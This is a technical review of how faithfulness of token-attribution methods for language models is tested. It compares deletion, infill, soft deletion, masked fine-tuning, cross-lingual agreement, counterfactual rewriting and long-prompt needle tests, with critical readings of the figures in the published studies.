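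On Llama-3.2 and e-SNLI, attention won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion but 42.6% under infill, while gradients won 83.7% and 83.4%. The two methods look about equally good under deletion, but a tester who used only infill would have rejected attention.

That gap of 44 points is an outlier, though. Across seven models and three short-text datasets, attention had a higher win rate with deletion than with infill in 14 of the 21 combinations, and the median gap was only 1.7 points. On long reviews, the win rate was higher with infill for four of the seven models, by as much as 23 points. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting 80% of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas infill preserves its length.

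Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of these involved gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call such results anti-faithful and warn that they actively mislead users. In one of their examples, gradients highlighted "a" and ignored "gorgeous". The warning is too strong for most of the 18. Only two are below 40%: gradients on GPT-2 and e-SNLI (29.5%), and gradients on DeepSeek and news articles (39.1%). Nine are within five points of 50%, and the margin of error is about five points where the study gives one.

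The low figures may also depend on details of the setup. For GPT-2 on e-SNLI, the win rate of gradients was 14.7%, 24.0% or 68.6%, depending on which of three prompts was used. In a multilingual test, attention on GPT-2 won 15.8% of comparisons in French. But when Basu and Chakraborty varied the share of tokens kept from 10% to 50%, attention always won at least 47% of comparisons in French, both on GPT-2 and on the other model they tried.

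### Do random controls cancel the damage?

Basu and Chakraborty argue that random controls cancel the effect of strange inputs, because both inputs in each comparison have lost the same number of tokens in the same way. An earlier experiment shows that controls can do this. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. They expected explanations to become less faithful on unfamiliar reviews, but many scores rose. With a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses, the comprehensiveness of DeepLIFT, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, was 0.16 on Yelp and 0.21 and 0.23 on two sets of film reviews. Random rankings scored 0.12, 0.17 and 0.19. DeepLIFT beat random by 0.04 in all three cases, so its higher scores on film reviews were not due to the method.

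Controls of this kind only cancel damage that depends on how many tokens are missing, but damage can also depend on which ones are missing. A method that tends to pick neighbouring words may leave a readable phrase such as "witty, seductive movie", while a random choice leaves scattered words. The readable phrase may score better because it is closer to normal text, whether or not the model relied on those words.

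A small test in the *ICE* study suggests that comparing with random choices does not cancel the damage done by altering the text. On 100 film-review sentences given to GPT-2, Basu and Chakraborty replaced tokens with a symbol for unknown words instead of deleting them. Attention's win rate fell from 59.8% to 12.9%, and that of gradients fell from 52.8% to 22.0%. A padding symbol gave similar results. The random choices put the same symbols in the same number of places, so if the comparison cancelled the damage, the win rates should have stayed the same or moved towards 50%. One possible cause is that ties count as losses. If the symbols damage the text so badly that almost every set of tokens scores zero, most comparisons will be ties.

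A win rate is therefore best read as a result for one way of altering the text. When two very different ways agree, as deletion and infill do for attention on Qwen and e-SNLI, damage to the text is a less likely explanation. Basu and Chakraborty offer some support for relying on agreement, but their evidence for this is only four hand-picked sentences. Gradients had plainly highlighted the wrong word in each, and both deletion and infill gave a win rate of 0%.

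### Soft deletion rewards high scores

Deletion uses only the ranking of tokens and treats everything above the cut-off alike. Zhao and Aletras proposed a soft version that also uses the size of the scores. For generative models, the test works on embeddings. Scale the attribution scores to lie between 0 and 1, and call them s(i). To test sufficiency, keep each token's embedding with probability s(i) and otherwise set it to zero. To test comprehensiveness, keep it with probability 1 − s(i). Then compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after, using the Hellinger distance:

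H(p, q) = √( ½ Σ (√p(v) − √q(v))² )

This is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no token in common. Let H₀ be the distance when all embeddings are zero. The two measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, are

Soft-NS = max(0, H₀ − H(keep)) / H₀

Soft-NC = H(remove) / H₀

"Soft" is a generous name for this version, since each embedding is still either intact or zero in any one draw.

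The more serious flaw is that a method can do well on both measures by giving every token a high score, even if the scores do not distinguish between tokens. If all scores are 0.9, the sufficiency test keeps 90% of the tokens and the output barely changes, while the comprehensiveness test removes 90% and the output changes a lot.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this in practice. On long film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, the sufficiency test kept an average of 80 tokens with random scores, 17 with attention, and 8 with value zeroing, which zeroes one token's representation at a time and measures the effect. Accordingly, random scores came second of eight methods on Soft-NS, with 0.132, while attention and value zeroing took the last two places, with 0.052 and 0.032.

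*Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) divides each method's soft score by the score of a random baseline, so values above 1 are better than random. This would show when a method does worse than random, but it can't correct the ranking of the methods, because it divides all their scores by the same number.

Huang and Chan's correction is to make every method keep the same share of tokens, π, before comparing them. They raise each score to a power α, which they choose so that

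(1/T) Σ s(i)^α = π

where T is the number of tokens. Suppose one method gives three tokens scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. The second set is the first set squared, so the methods agree on the order, but the first keeps 1.5 tokens on average and the second only 1.07. With α = 2 for the first method and α = 1 for the second, the scores become identical and so do the test results. Huang and Chan repeat the test for 19 values of π between 0.05 and 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

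On the same long reviews, random scores then dropped to last place for sufficiency, while attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two. The same two methods led on Mistral-7B. Results from the uncorrected soft test therefore need rechecking, including the 2025 result that put Noiser first.

The corrected comprehensiveness test still has problems. On film-review sentences, random scores ranked first among nine methods on one model and second on the other. On Llama-3.1-70B, random scores beat integrated gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT on average across five datasets. Removing equal amounts makes the comparison fairer, but, as Huang and Chan acknowledge, a prompt full of zeros is still a strange input.

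Huang and Chan's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the highest average comprehensiveness on all three models. It combines gradients with a loosened form of attention and adds up the results over several layers. However, they chose the number of layers for each dataset and model based on what scored best on these same measures. The other methods mostly ran with default settings, so part of the lead may come from tuning.

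### Training the model to expect gaps

Another way to deal with unusual inputs is to train the model on them. Researchers have tried this after removing the tokens, during fine-tuning and during the original training.

In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) masked the top-ranked tokens throughout a dataset, trained a new model on the masked texts and measured its performance. If the attribution method had found the important tokens, the new model should do worse than one trained on randomly masked texts. They then computed new attribution scores, masked more tokens and trained again, because some tokens are redundant. If a review contains both "superb" and "wonderful", masking one lets the new model rely on the other, so a good method looks bad until both are masked. They tested four methods on eight datasets and two types of model,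 and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

Retraining takes a lot of compute because every method needs a new series of models. It can also leak the label. If a method masks the positive words in positive reviews and the negative words in negative ones, the new model can learn the label from what is left. The biggest drawback is that the retrained model is not the one being explained. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, raise all three objections and propose training only once. During fine-tuning, they leave half of each batch intact and mask a random share of the tokens in the other half, from none to all. Testers can then mask any tokens without retraining.

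Masking random tokens during fine-tuning did not reduce accuracy on 16 classification datasets, though training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, and some runs on two artificial reasoning tasks failed to converge. Random masking does not guarantee that training covers the particular patterns a method chooses, so the researchers used a statistical test to check. In this test, texts masked according to each method's ranking were typical inputs for the model after masked fine-tuning, but often not after ordinary fine-tuning.

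They then masked tokens in order of rank and measured the area between each method's accuracy curve and the curve for random masking. On film-review sentences, occlusion scored 51.6, integrated gradients 31.8 and the gradient norm 12.2. Gradient times input scored −3.7, worse than random. A direct search for the highest-scoring order reached only 56.4, so occlusion was close to the maximum. Occlusion had an advantage on this test because it also works by masking tokens.

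The results describe the model after masked fine-tuning, so a team has tested the model it uses only if it deploys the fine-tuned version. Hase and colleagues trained models on masked texts in a similar way and compared them with ordinary models. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best random deletions lowered an ordinary model's confidence by 56 points and that of a model trained on masked texts by 32. Average accuracy over their datasets hardly differed, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that the two models react to deletion in the same way.

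Madsen and colleagues used only RoBERTa classifiers, which were already pretrained with a mask token, and left GPT-style models to future work. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how the company Guide Labs went further and trained a diffusion model, Steerling-8B, on masked texts from the start. This required training an entirely new model on 1.35 trillion tokens. On average, its benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The difference cannot be put down to masking alone, because Steerling-8B also has a special layer of human-readable concepts. Its attributions do not show what other models, such as Llama or GPT, relied on.

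### Comparing translations

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) tested faithfulness without removing tokens. They used Jacovi and Goldberg's idea that a method is unfaithful if it explains similar inputs and outputs differently. As the similar inputs, they compared sentences with their translations, since both are normal sentences for a multilingual model.

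The test has four steps:

1. Compute attribution scores for an English text and for its translation.
2. Match the words with an alignment program.
3. Add up the scores of all words that correspond to one English word. For "8pm", for instance, this means adding the scores of the German "20" and "Uhr".
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of scores for the English words.

Zaman and Belinkov used multilingual BERT and a similar model, XLM-R, on sentence pairs like those in e-SNLI, with translations into Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. They compared 13 variants of eight attribution methods. The table shows six of them, with the predicted class's score as the target:

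| Method | Correlation between languages | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, norm | 0.72 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Gradient times input, average | 0.06 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Layer activation, norm | 0.70 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.297 | 0.289 |

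The cross-lingual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 across methods, compared with 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that in deletion tests, noise from strange inputs hides the differences between methods. They may be right, but correlations and falls in probability are on different scales, so the standard deviations alone aren't enough evidence. Comparing the differences between methods with the differences between repeated runs would be a better test.

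A wide spread also doesn't mean the test measures faithfulness. Layer activation had the second-highest correlation, yet it only measures how strongly the units at each word respond and ignores the output being explained. It would give the same scores for "contradicts" as for "follows from". A word and its translation probably cause similar activity in a multilingual model, which is enough to produce a high correlation. The deletion test worked better here, since layer activation had the worst sufficiency of all the variants.

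A faithful method can also fail the test. Madsen and colleagues object that a model may rely on different clues in different languages, so a faithful method should then give different scores. Agreement between languages also rose with the models' accuracy. Averaged over methods, the correlation with English was 0.41 for Spanish, where the models were 77% accurate, and 0.14 for Thai, where they were 63% accurate. Low agreement may therefore reflect the model's lower accuracy in a language as much as a flaw in the method.

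### Do faithful scores match human highlights?

Basu and Chakraborty tested whether faithful explanations also tend to look right to people, using GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral on e-SNLI, which comes with human highlights. For each text, they compared the win rate of a method's top tokens with the overlap between those tokens and the human highlights. The correlation was between −0.02 and 0.03 in all six combinations of model and method. They conclude that faithfulness and plausibility are independent, which would mean that human highlights can't replace all these tests.

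A simpler explanation for GPT-2's results is that the model can't do the task. In the study's comparison of prompts, it got 31–34% of e-SNLI questions right, no better than guessing among three labels, so there is no reason to expect it to rely on the words that people consider decisive. The results for DeepSeek and Mistral are more informative, although they also come from a single dataset.

Comparing methods rather than texts gives a different result. Zaman and Belinkov also measured how well each of their 13 variants matched the human highlights in e-SNLI. These scores correlate with the cross-lingual scores at about 0.43, or about 0.95 without the two layer-activation variants. They stress that different methods came first on the two measures, but the norm version of gradient times input, which was best across languages, scored 0.651 on agreement with people, only slightly below the winner's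 0.653.

DeYoung and colleagues got mixed results when they deleted tokens. On film reviews, attention matched human highlights better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had higher comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI, LIME scored higher on both. Agreement with people may help to rule out poor methods on some tasks, but Basu and Chakraborty's results suggest that it is very weak evidence that the highlights on a particular text are faithful.

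## Rewriting the highlighted tokens into fluent text

Deleting words leaves broken sentences, and comparing the result with random deletions corrects for only part of this problem. Researchers can instead replace the words, so that the model receives normal text. They began by replacing one word at a time. By 2024, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh were using a second language model to rewrite up to half of a text until the first model's answer changed.

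### Filling a single gap

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) uses the example sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun." A classifier gave it a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with padding lowered the probability to 0.890, so the comma seemed to matter. Replacing it with "a" gave 0.977, and replacing it with "not" gave 0.457. The paper's method, input marginalization, averages the classifier's output over possible replacements, weighting each by the probability BERT assigns it. BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 here, so it hardly affects the average.

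Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, proposed nearly the same method. They worried about classifiers that treat any broken sentence as negative. With such a classifier, deleting words one at a time would make every word of a positive review look important and no word of a negative one.

One of their examples is the negative review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". Their method gave "forced" a high score, while deletion and three gradient methods gave it low scores. When "old", "cold" or "quiet" replaced it, the model still gave the negative label a probability of about 1. With "warm", "beautiful" or "wonderful", the probability was below 0.001. The model could label the review negative without "forced", and much of the word's score came from how other words in its position would change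 the prediction.

Harbecke and Alt also defined a score that ignores which word is actually in the position. It is the standard deviation of the output over all the replacements.

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found no evidence that replacing a removed word is better than deleting it. They removed the top-ranked words of film-review sentences one by one and averaged the classifier's probability, so a lower score is better. When they deleted the words, occlusion scored 0.424 and input marginalization 0.473. When they replaced the words with BERT's suggestions, occlusion scored 0.507 and input marginalization 0.492. Each method scored better when the test removed words the same way the method does. Kim and colleagues had used only the BERT version of the test and had not compared their method with plain deletion.

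Pham and colleagues then removed the words each method ranked highest from the training data and trained new classifiers. Accuracy was 74.6% after removing occlusion's top 10% of words, 76.2% after removing input marginalization's, and 89.2% after removing random words. This small advantage for occlusion was the only statistically significant difference between the two methods. They did about equally well at higher percentages or when BERT's suggestions filled the gaps.

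One reason is that removing a single word lowered accuracy on the sentences by only 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 when BERT filled the gap. LIME removes about half the words at a time, which lowered accuracy by 16.4 points. With LIME, infill did help slightly but consistently in the tests with retrained classifiers.

The other reason is a flaw in the averaging. Let q be the probability BERT gives to the original word, and g the average target score with the other candidates. The fall in the target score is then

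f(x) − [q f(x) + (1 − q) g] = (1 − q) · (f(x) − g)

In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. The score for "hot" therefore can't exceed 0.0003 on a probability scale, however much the classifier relies on the word. Pham and colleagues replaced the classifier's last layer with random numbers three times, and the score stayed near zero each time. The score correctly measures how little "hot" adds to its context, but a classifier can still rely on a predictable word.

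The method in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* has the same limit, because its average also includes the original token. If that token has probability B in its position, its score is at most log(1/B), which is 0.02 when B is 0.98.

### Rewriting until the answer flips

Deletion has another problem, unrelated to broken text. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two sentences that differ only in the last word, which is "good" in one and "bad" in the other. An attribution method correctly highlights that word in both, and deleting it leaves two identical sentences. If the model classifies the remaining text as positive, the method passes on the "bad" sentence and fails on the "good" one.

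One proposed test measures how small a change to the highlighted features is enough to flip the prediction. Logistic regression is simple enough to show which features matter, so it provides a correct ranking of explanation methods to check the test against. On film reviews, the test's ranking of six methods had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with the correct ranking, compared with 0.73 for comprehensiveness. This means the test ordered one pair of methods wrongly and comprehensiveness ordered two wrongly. On text, the test changes embeddings freely, so the altered inputs generally do not consist of real words.

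Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh kept the idea of flipping the prediction but had a language model, the editor, write real text. They proceeded in four steps:

1. Train the editor. Hide 5–50% of the tokens in each training text at random, show the editor what remains together with the correct label, and train it to write out the original.
2. Give a new text to the model under test. Score each token for its influence on the chosen label rather than the runner-up.
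3. Hide the top 10% of tokens and ask the editor to fill the gaps, but give it the runner-up label.
4. If the model's answer doesn't change, hide 20% and try again, and continue in steps of 10 points up to 50%.

The method that needs the fewest hidden tokens counts as the most faithful. The tests used two versions of Gemma-2b, a small Google model, one fine-tuned on each dataset and the other the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The editors were Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-2.8B and the larger GPT-J. Each result covers 200 texts.

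### Whether the new text was normal

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an altered text as out-of-distribution if it was less likely under the tested model than 99% of the original texts. The table gives the share of altered film-review sentences that were out-of-distribution, averaged over the five levels of replacement. The ranges cover six attribution methods.

| What happened to the tokens | Instruction-tuned model | Fine-tuned model |
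|---|---|---|
| Unknown-word token | 97.3–100% | 0.6–3.4% |
| Mask token | 93.3–99.5% | 0.0–0.5% |
| Blocked attention | 62.6–80.9% | 0.0–0.1% |
| Erasure | 19.9–83.8% | 0.3–2.3% |
| Rewriting by an editor | 0.7–10.9% | 0.4–2.4% |

For the instruction-tuned model, rewriting clearly produced more normal text than the alternatives. Erasing tokens chosen by the gradient norm left 20% of the texts out of range, while erasing those chosen by gradient times input left 84% out of range. Random controls would not have cancelled this difference, because both methods erased the same number of tokens.

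Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh interpret the low figures for the fine-tuned model as evidence that it handles damaged text well. But the measure may have stopped working. By definition, about 1% of the untouched texts fall outside the range, yet sometimes 0.0% of the texts full of mask tokens did. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's general knowledge of language, so its likelihoods may no longer reflect how strange a text is.

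A likely text can also make little sense. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to make a negative film review positive. The reviewer had given the film a 2 instead of a 1 and called it "without a doubt the worst movie". GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but left the rating unchanged.

### Which methods needed the fewest changes

The table shows the average percentage of hidden tokens with the smallest editor. Lower is better.

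| Method | Sentences, fine-tuned | Long reviews, fine-tuned | News, fine-tuned | Sentences, instruction-tuned | Long reviews, instruction-tuned | News, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient times input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Occlusion | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
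| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random choice | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

On the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and occlusion did much better than the other methods on both kinds of film review. On the instruction-tuned model, the methods differed little, and on news articles none consistently beat random choice.

The 50% cap understates the differences because a text that never flips counts as 50%. For sentences and the fine-tuned model, the editor flipped 67.5% of the texts with the gradient norm's tokens, 22.5% with random tokens and 18.5% with those from integrated gradients. From these figures, one can calculate that successful flips took on average 26% of the tokens with the gradient norm, 26% with random choice and 27% with integrated gradients. The test is meant to measure how few changes are enough, but these three methods differed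 almost entirely in how often the editor succeeded at all.

The poor result for integrated gradients is weak evidence against the method. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used a zero baseline and only five points on the path, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues had needed at least 20. For integrated gradients and KernelSHAP, but not the other methods, they also computed separate scores for the chosen label and the runner-up and divided each set by its vector length before subtracting. Suppose two tokens score 4 and 3 for the chosen label, and 0 and 1 for the runner-up. Plain subtraction gives 4 and 2. Dividing first by the lengths, 5 and 1, gives 0.8 and −0.4, so the second token seems to count against the label it supports. This step may partly explain why these were the two methods that did no better than random choice on the fine-tuned model.

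The results for GPT-J as editor on news articles with the instruction-tuned model contain an error. The reported flip rate for integrated gradients is 12%. The other 88% of texts count as 50 each, so the average must be at least 44, but the reported average is 38.6. The other methods' figures in that column have the same inconsistency.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's best argument for rewriting is that the three editors ranked the attribution methods similarly on the instruction-tuned model, while the other ways of replacing tokens gave conflicting rankings. However, all three editors learned the same task from the same data, so they may share a bias.

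### What the editor adds

An editor that has to reach a different label removes the old words and also writes new evidence. The total change in the target score is the sum of two effects:

f(x) − f(x with new words) = [f(x) − f(x with gaps)] + [f(x with gaps) − f(x with new words)]

The first bracket is the effect of losing the old words, which is what an attribution score is usually meant to measure. The second is the effect of the editor's new words. Suppose that in the review "The acting is superb and the music is loud", "superb" raises the log-odds of a positive verdict to 2 and "loud" contributes nothing. If changing "loud" to "unbearable" lowers the log-odds by 3, the verdict flips. The first bracket is 0 and the second is 3. A method that highlighted "loud" would pass the test, although the model had not relied on that word.

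A flip therefore shows that a word in that position could change the answer. This helps someone who wants to change the answer, but it doesn't show that the original word mattered. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge the related risk that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test.

Their random controls suggest that the effect is large. With GPT-J as editor, rewriting randomly chosen tokens flipped the instruction-tuned model's prediction on 55.5% of the long reviews. No attribution method had selected those tokens, though some of them will have mattered, since the editor could replace up to half the text.

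The confound may also favour the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes at a position. This fits Harbecke and Alt's results, in which the size of the gradient correlated more closely with their position score than with their score for the actual word on all three tasks. The differences were modest, for example 0.37 against 0.30 on film-review sentences. The gradient norm could therefore score best in a rewriting test by finding good places for new evidence.

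Infill without a target label avoids this deliberate push, but *ICE* warns that infill retrieved from the same dataset may preserve some of the original signal and make a method look less faithful than it is.

### Stronger editors

*A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five ways of rewriting texts to change a BERT classifier's output. Language models wrote natural text but often failed to change the label. Older methods that substitute words using the classifier's internals were more successful.

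Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *iFlip*, largely solved this for film reviews by sending failed rewrites back to the editor with feedback. One kind of feedback named the words that an attribution method considered important to the classifier. As controls, they named random words, the least important words or none. These are the percentages of labels flipped with OLMo2-7B as editor and BERT as classifier, with ranges over four attribution methods:

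| Words named to the editor | Long film reviews | News | Sentence pairs, first sentence edited | Sentence pairs, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| Random | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| Least important | 96.8–98.0 | 72.5–77.6 | 55.6–61.2 | 75.4–78.0 |
| Most important | 96.8–97.8 | 73.0–80.2 | 55.8–62.4 | 73.6–81.0 |

On film reviews, the choice of words given to the editor made almost no difference. When the editor changed the first sentence of a pair, random words worked better than the most important words from any of the four methods. According to the researchers, this happened because the editors did not keep to the named words and often rephrased whole sentences. The flip rate from such an editor can't be used to rank attribution methods. The size of the edit may be more informative, since naming the most important words led to 11%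 fewer edits on average than naming the least important ones.

*FitCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, claims a closer link between attribution and rewriting. It reports a strong correlation between the faithfulness of attribution scores and the quality of the rewritten texts, but it compares only four attribution methods, so each correlation rests on six pairs. On news articles with Qwen2.5-72B as editor, the plain gradient led to the most flips (77%) despite having the lowest comprehensiveness. Leaving out the important words cut its flip rate to 41.5%, but lowered the rates for the other three methods by less than five points. On film-review sentences, the drop was at most 2.5 points for any method. The experiment also does not test whether BERT relied on the highlighted words, because the attribution scores explained a BERT classifier while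 the flips were changes in the editor's own classification.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) notes that flip rates and small edits don't show whether a rewrite changed the parts of the text that mattered, so it also measures how many edits fall on evidence that people had marked. This detects an editor that changes "loud" and leaves "superb" alone, but it measures plausibility, not faithfulness.

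Reber and colleagues come closest to separating an editor's intended change from its side effects, though they don't study individual tokens. They study how attributes of a whole text, such as its sentiment, affect reward models, which score other models' answers. GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when it changed the sentiment, so comparing the original with the rewrite mixed the two effects. They therefore had GPT-4o change the rewrite back to the original sentiment and compared the two rewrites, which both had the errors corrected. They prove that this comparison gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the reward independently of the attribute.

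Rewriting twice would remove an editor's general habits from a token test, but not the new evidence, which differs between the two directions by design. To measure that evidence, a tester could have the same editor fill the same gaps many times without a label and use the average as the middle term in the sum above. The difference between the original and this average would estimate the effect of losing the old words, but the estimate would still be too small for words that the editor can guess from context, such as "hot" in "hot air balloons".

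## Finding one relevant sentence in a long prompt

Most of the tests described so far used short texts, from single sentences to film reviews. But people now give language models prompts of thousands of tokens, such as contracts or search results, and want to know which sentence an answer came from. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested attribution methods on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They hid a made-up password in irrelevant text, asked the model for it, and measured how much of the attribution went to the wrong tokens.

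### The needle test

Each prompt starts with a system prompt, which gives general instructions. A long stretch of irrelevant text follows, for example an essay about taking earplugs to an island. Somewhere in this text is the sentence "The password to get into the zone of Hagazin is 'Yin'", and the prompt ends with a question asking for the password. Zhang and colleagues first checked that the model answered correctly. They then explained the token "Yin", rescaled each method's scores to add up to 1, and calculated

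hit ratio = (attribution on system prompt + password sentence + question) / total attribution

They tested the gradient norm, gradient times input, TokenSHAP, AT2, Token Distribution Dynamics (TDD) and AtMan. TDD translates the model's internal vectors into next-token probabilities and scores each prompt token by how these probabilities shift. AtMan changes the model's attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. As a baseline, they also gave every token an equal score. The table shows hit ratios in per cent for different prompt lengths, averaged over password positions. The last row is their own method, attention bias optimization (ABO).

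| Method | Llama-2-7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama-2-7B, 4,000 | Mistral-7B, 1,000 | Mistral-7B, 3,000 | Mistral-7B, 5,000 | Mistral-7B, 10,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, 1,000 | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 7.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 8.2 | 0.8 |
| Gradient norm | 11.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Gradient times input | 12.2 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 10.3 | 1.5 |
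| TokenSHAP | 17.7 | 5.2 | 15.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 | 3.7 | 16.7 | 3.8 |
| TDD | 15.6 | 3.4 | 13.3 | 9.2 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| AtMan | 19.9 | 4.3 | 20.2 | 13.3 | 7.2 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| AT2 | 21.2 | 6.6 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 21.8 | 5.0 |
| ABO | 41.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 15.4 | 38.9 | 15.4 |

On Mistral-7B, AT2 was the best of the existing methods, but it put 80% of its attribution on irrelevant text in 1,000-token prompts and 94% in 10,000-token prompts. Much of the misplaced attribution went to common words such as "the" and "of" and to sentence and paragraph breaks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most widely used methods can be actively misleading in long prompts.

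### Attention bias optimization

ABO came from an experiment with three sentences that gave different passwords, "Yin", "Vin" and "Kin". The models consistently favoured the first. Zhang and colleagues then added a number to the attention logits (the values that softmax turns into attention weights) of every token in the second sentence. As they increased this number, the probability of "Vin" rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the answer changed from "Yin" to "Vin".

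ABO searches for such numbers for all prompt tokens at once. With the query and key vectors from before, the attention logit becomes

q(i)·k(j) / √d + α(j)

where α(j) is the bias of token j, which is the same in every layer and head. A bias of 0.69 doubles the token's weight relative to the others, and a bias of −0.69 halves it. ABO adjusts the biases to minimise

L(α) = −log p(y | x, α) + λ Σ σ(α(i))

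Here y is the target token, σ(a) is 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), and λ is between 0.1 and 1. The first term favours biases that make the target token likely. The second is a penalty that lowers every token's bias, so only tokens that the answer needs should keep a high one. The search takes 50 to 200 steps, and the learned biases provide the scores.

ABO had by far the highest hit ratios, with 45.3% at 1,000 tokens and 15.4% at 10,000 on Mistral-7B. Even so, most of its attribution was on irrelevant text.

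The loss function also has a flaw. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so subtracting the same number from every bias lowers the penalty without changing the attention weights. For a one-token answer, the loss therefore has no minimum, and the final scores must depend partly on the random starting values and on when the search stops. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, and they report averages over three runs without error bars.

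### Why the hit ratio falls with length

The relevant text stays the same length as the prompt grows. The equal-score row implies that the relevant text was about 72 tokens long on Mistral-7B, so a 10,000-token prompt contained about 9,928 irrelevant ones. Small scores on that many tokens add up to a large total. For a hit ratio of 50%, the average relevant token would need about 138 times the score of the average irrelevant one.

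Comparing each method with equal scores is therefore more informative. On Mistral-7B, AT2's hit ratio rose from 2.8 times the equal-score figure at 1,000 tokens to 7.8 times at 10,000, and ABO's rose from 6.3 to 21.4 times. The gradient norm's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 1.7 times that figure. By this measure, AT2 and ABO separated relevant from irrelevant text better in longer prompts, while the gradient norm was never much better than equal scores.

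This comparison is also biased, because a perfect method could reach only 14 times the equal-score figure at 1,000 tokens but 139 times at 10,000. Comparing average scores per token avoids this ceiling. AT2's average relevant token scored 3.3 times as much as its average irrelevant token at 1,000 tokens, and 8.2 times as much at 10,000. If the advantage had stayed at 3.3 times, the hit ratio would have dropped to 2.3% instead of 5.6%, so the growing number of irrelevant tokens more than explains AT2's fall on Mistral-7B.

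On Llama-2-7B, some methods did get worse. AtMan scored 2.7 times the equal-score figure at 1,000 tokens and 5.1 times at 3,000, but 2.3 times at 4,000. At 4,000 tokens, gradient times input did slightly worse than equal scores.

Length also affects the test in which Pramanik and colleagues mixed a story with a science passage. Because the test subtracts the attribution on the whole story, a method that gave every token the same score would usually get a negative result. This may partly explain why five of the ten methods they compared, including integrated gradients and attention rollout, had negative results on all four models.

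A method can have a high hit ratio without finding the password. In the published Llama example, the password sentence has 17 of the roughly 75 tokens that count as relevant, and the rest belong to the system prompt and the question. A method that gave its entire score to the last word of the question would have a hit ratio of 100%.

### Mass and ranking

The hit ratio measures the share of the total attribution that falls on the relevant tokens, but many users only need a ranking. Suppose a method gives each of the 72 relevant tokens a score of 1.5 and each of the 9,928 others a score of 1. It ranks every relevant token above all the others, but its hit ratio is only 1.1%, about the same as the gradient norm's 1.2%.

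Mass also depends on the scale of the scores, a problem Huang and Chan had found in soft deletion too. Squaring positive scores keeps their order but gives the high ones a larger share. If AT2 gave every relevant token one score and every irrelevant token another, squaring would raise its hit ratio at 1,000 tokens from 20% to 46%, slightly above ABO's. Real scores vary within each group, so the true figure would differ. ABO's penalty lowers the scores of unneeded tokens, so some of its lead may come from scale.

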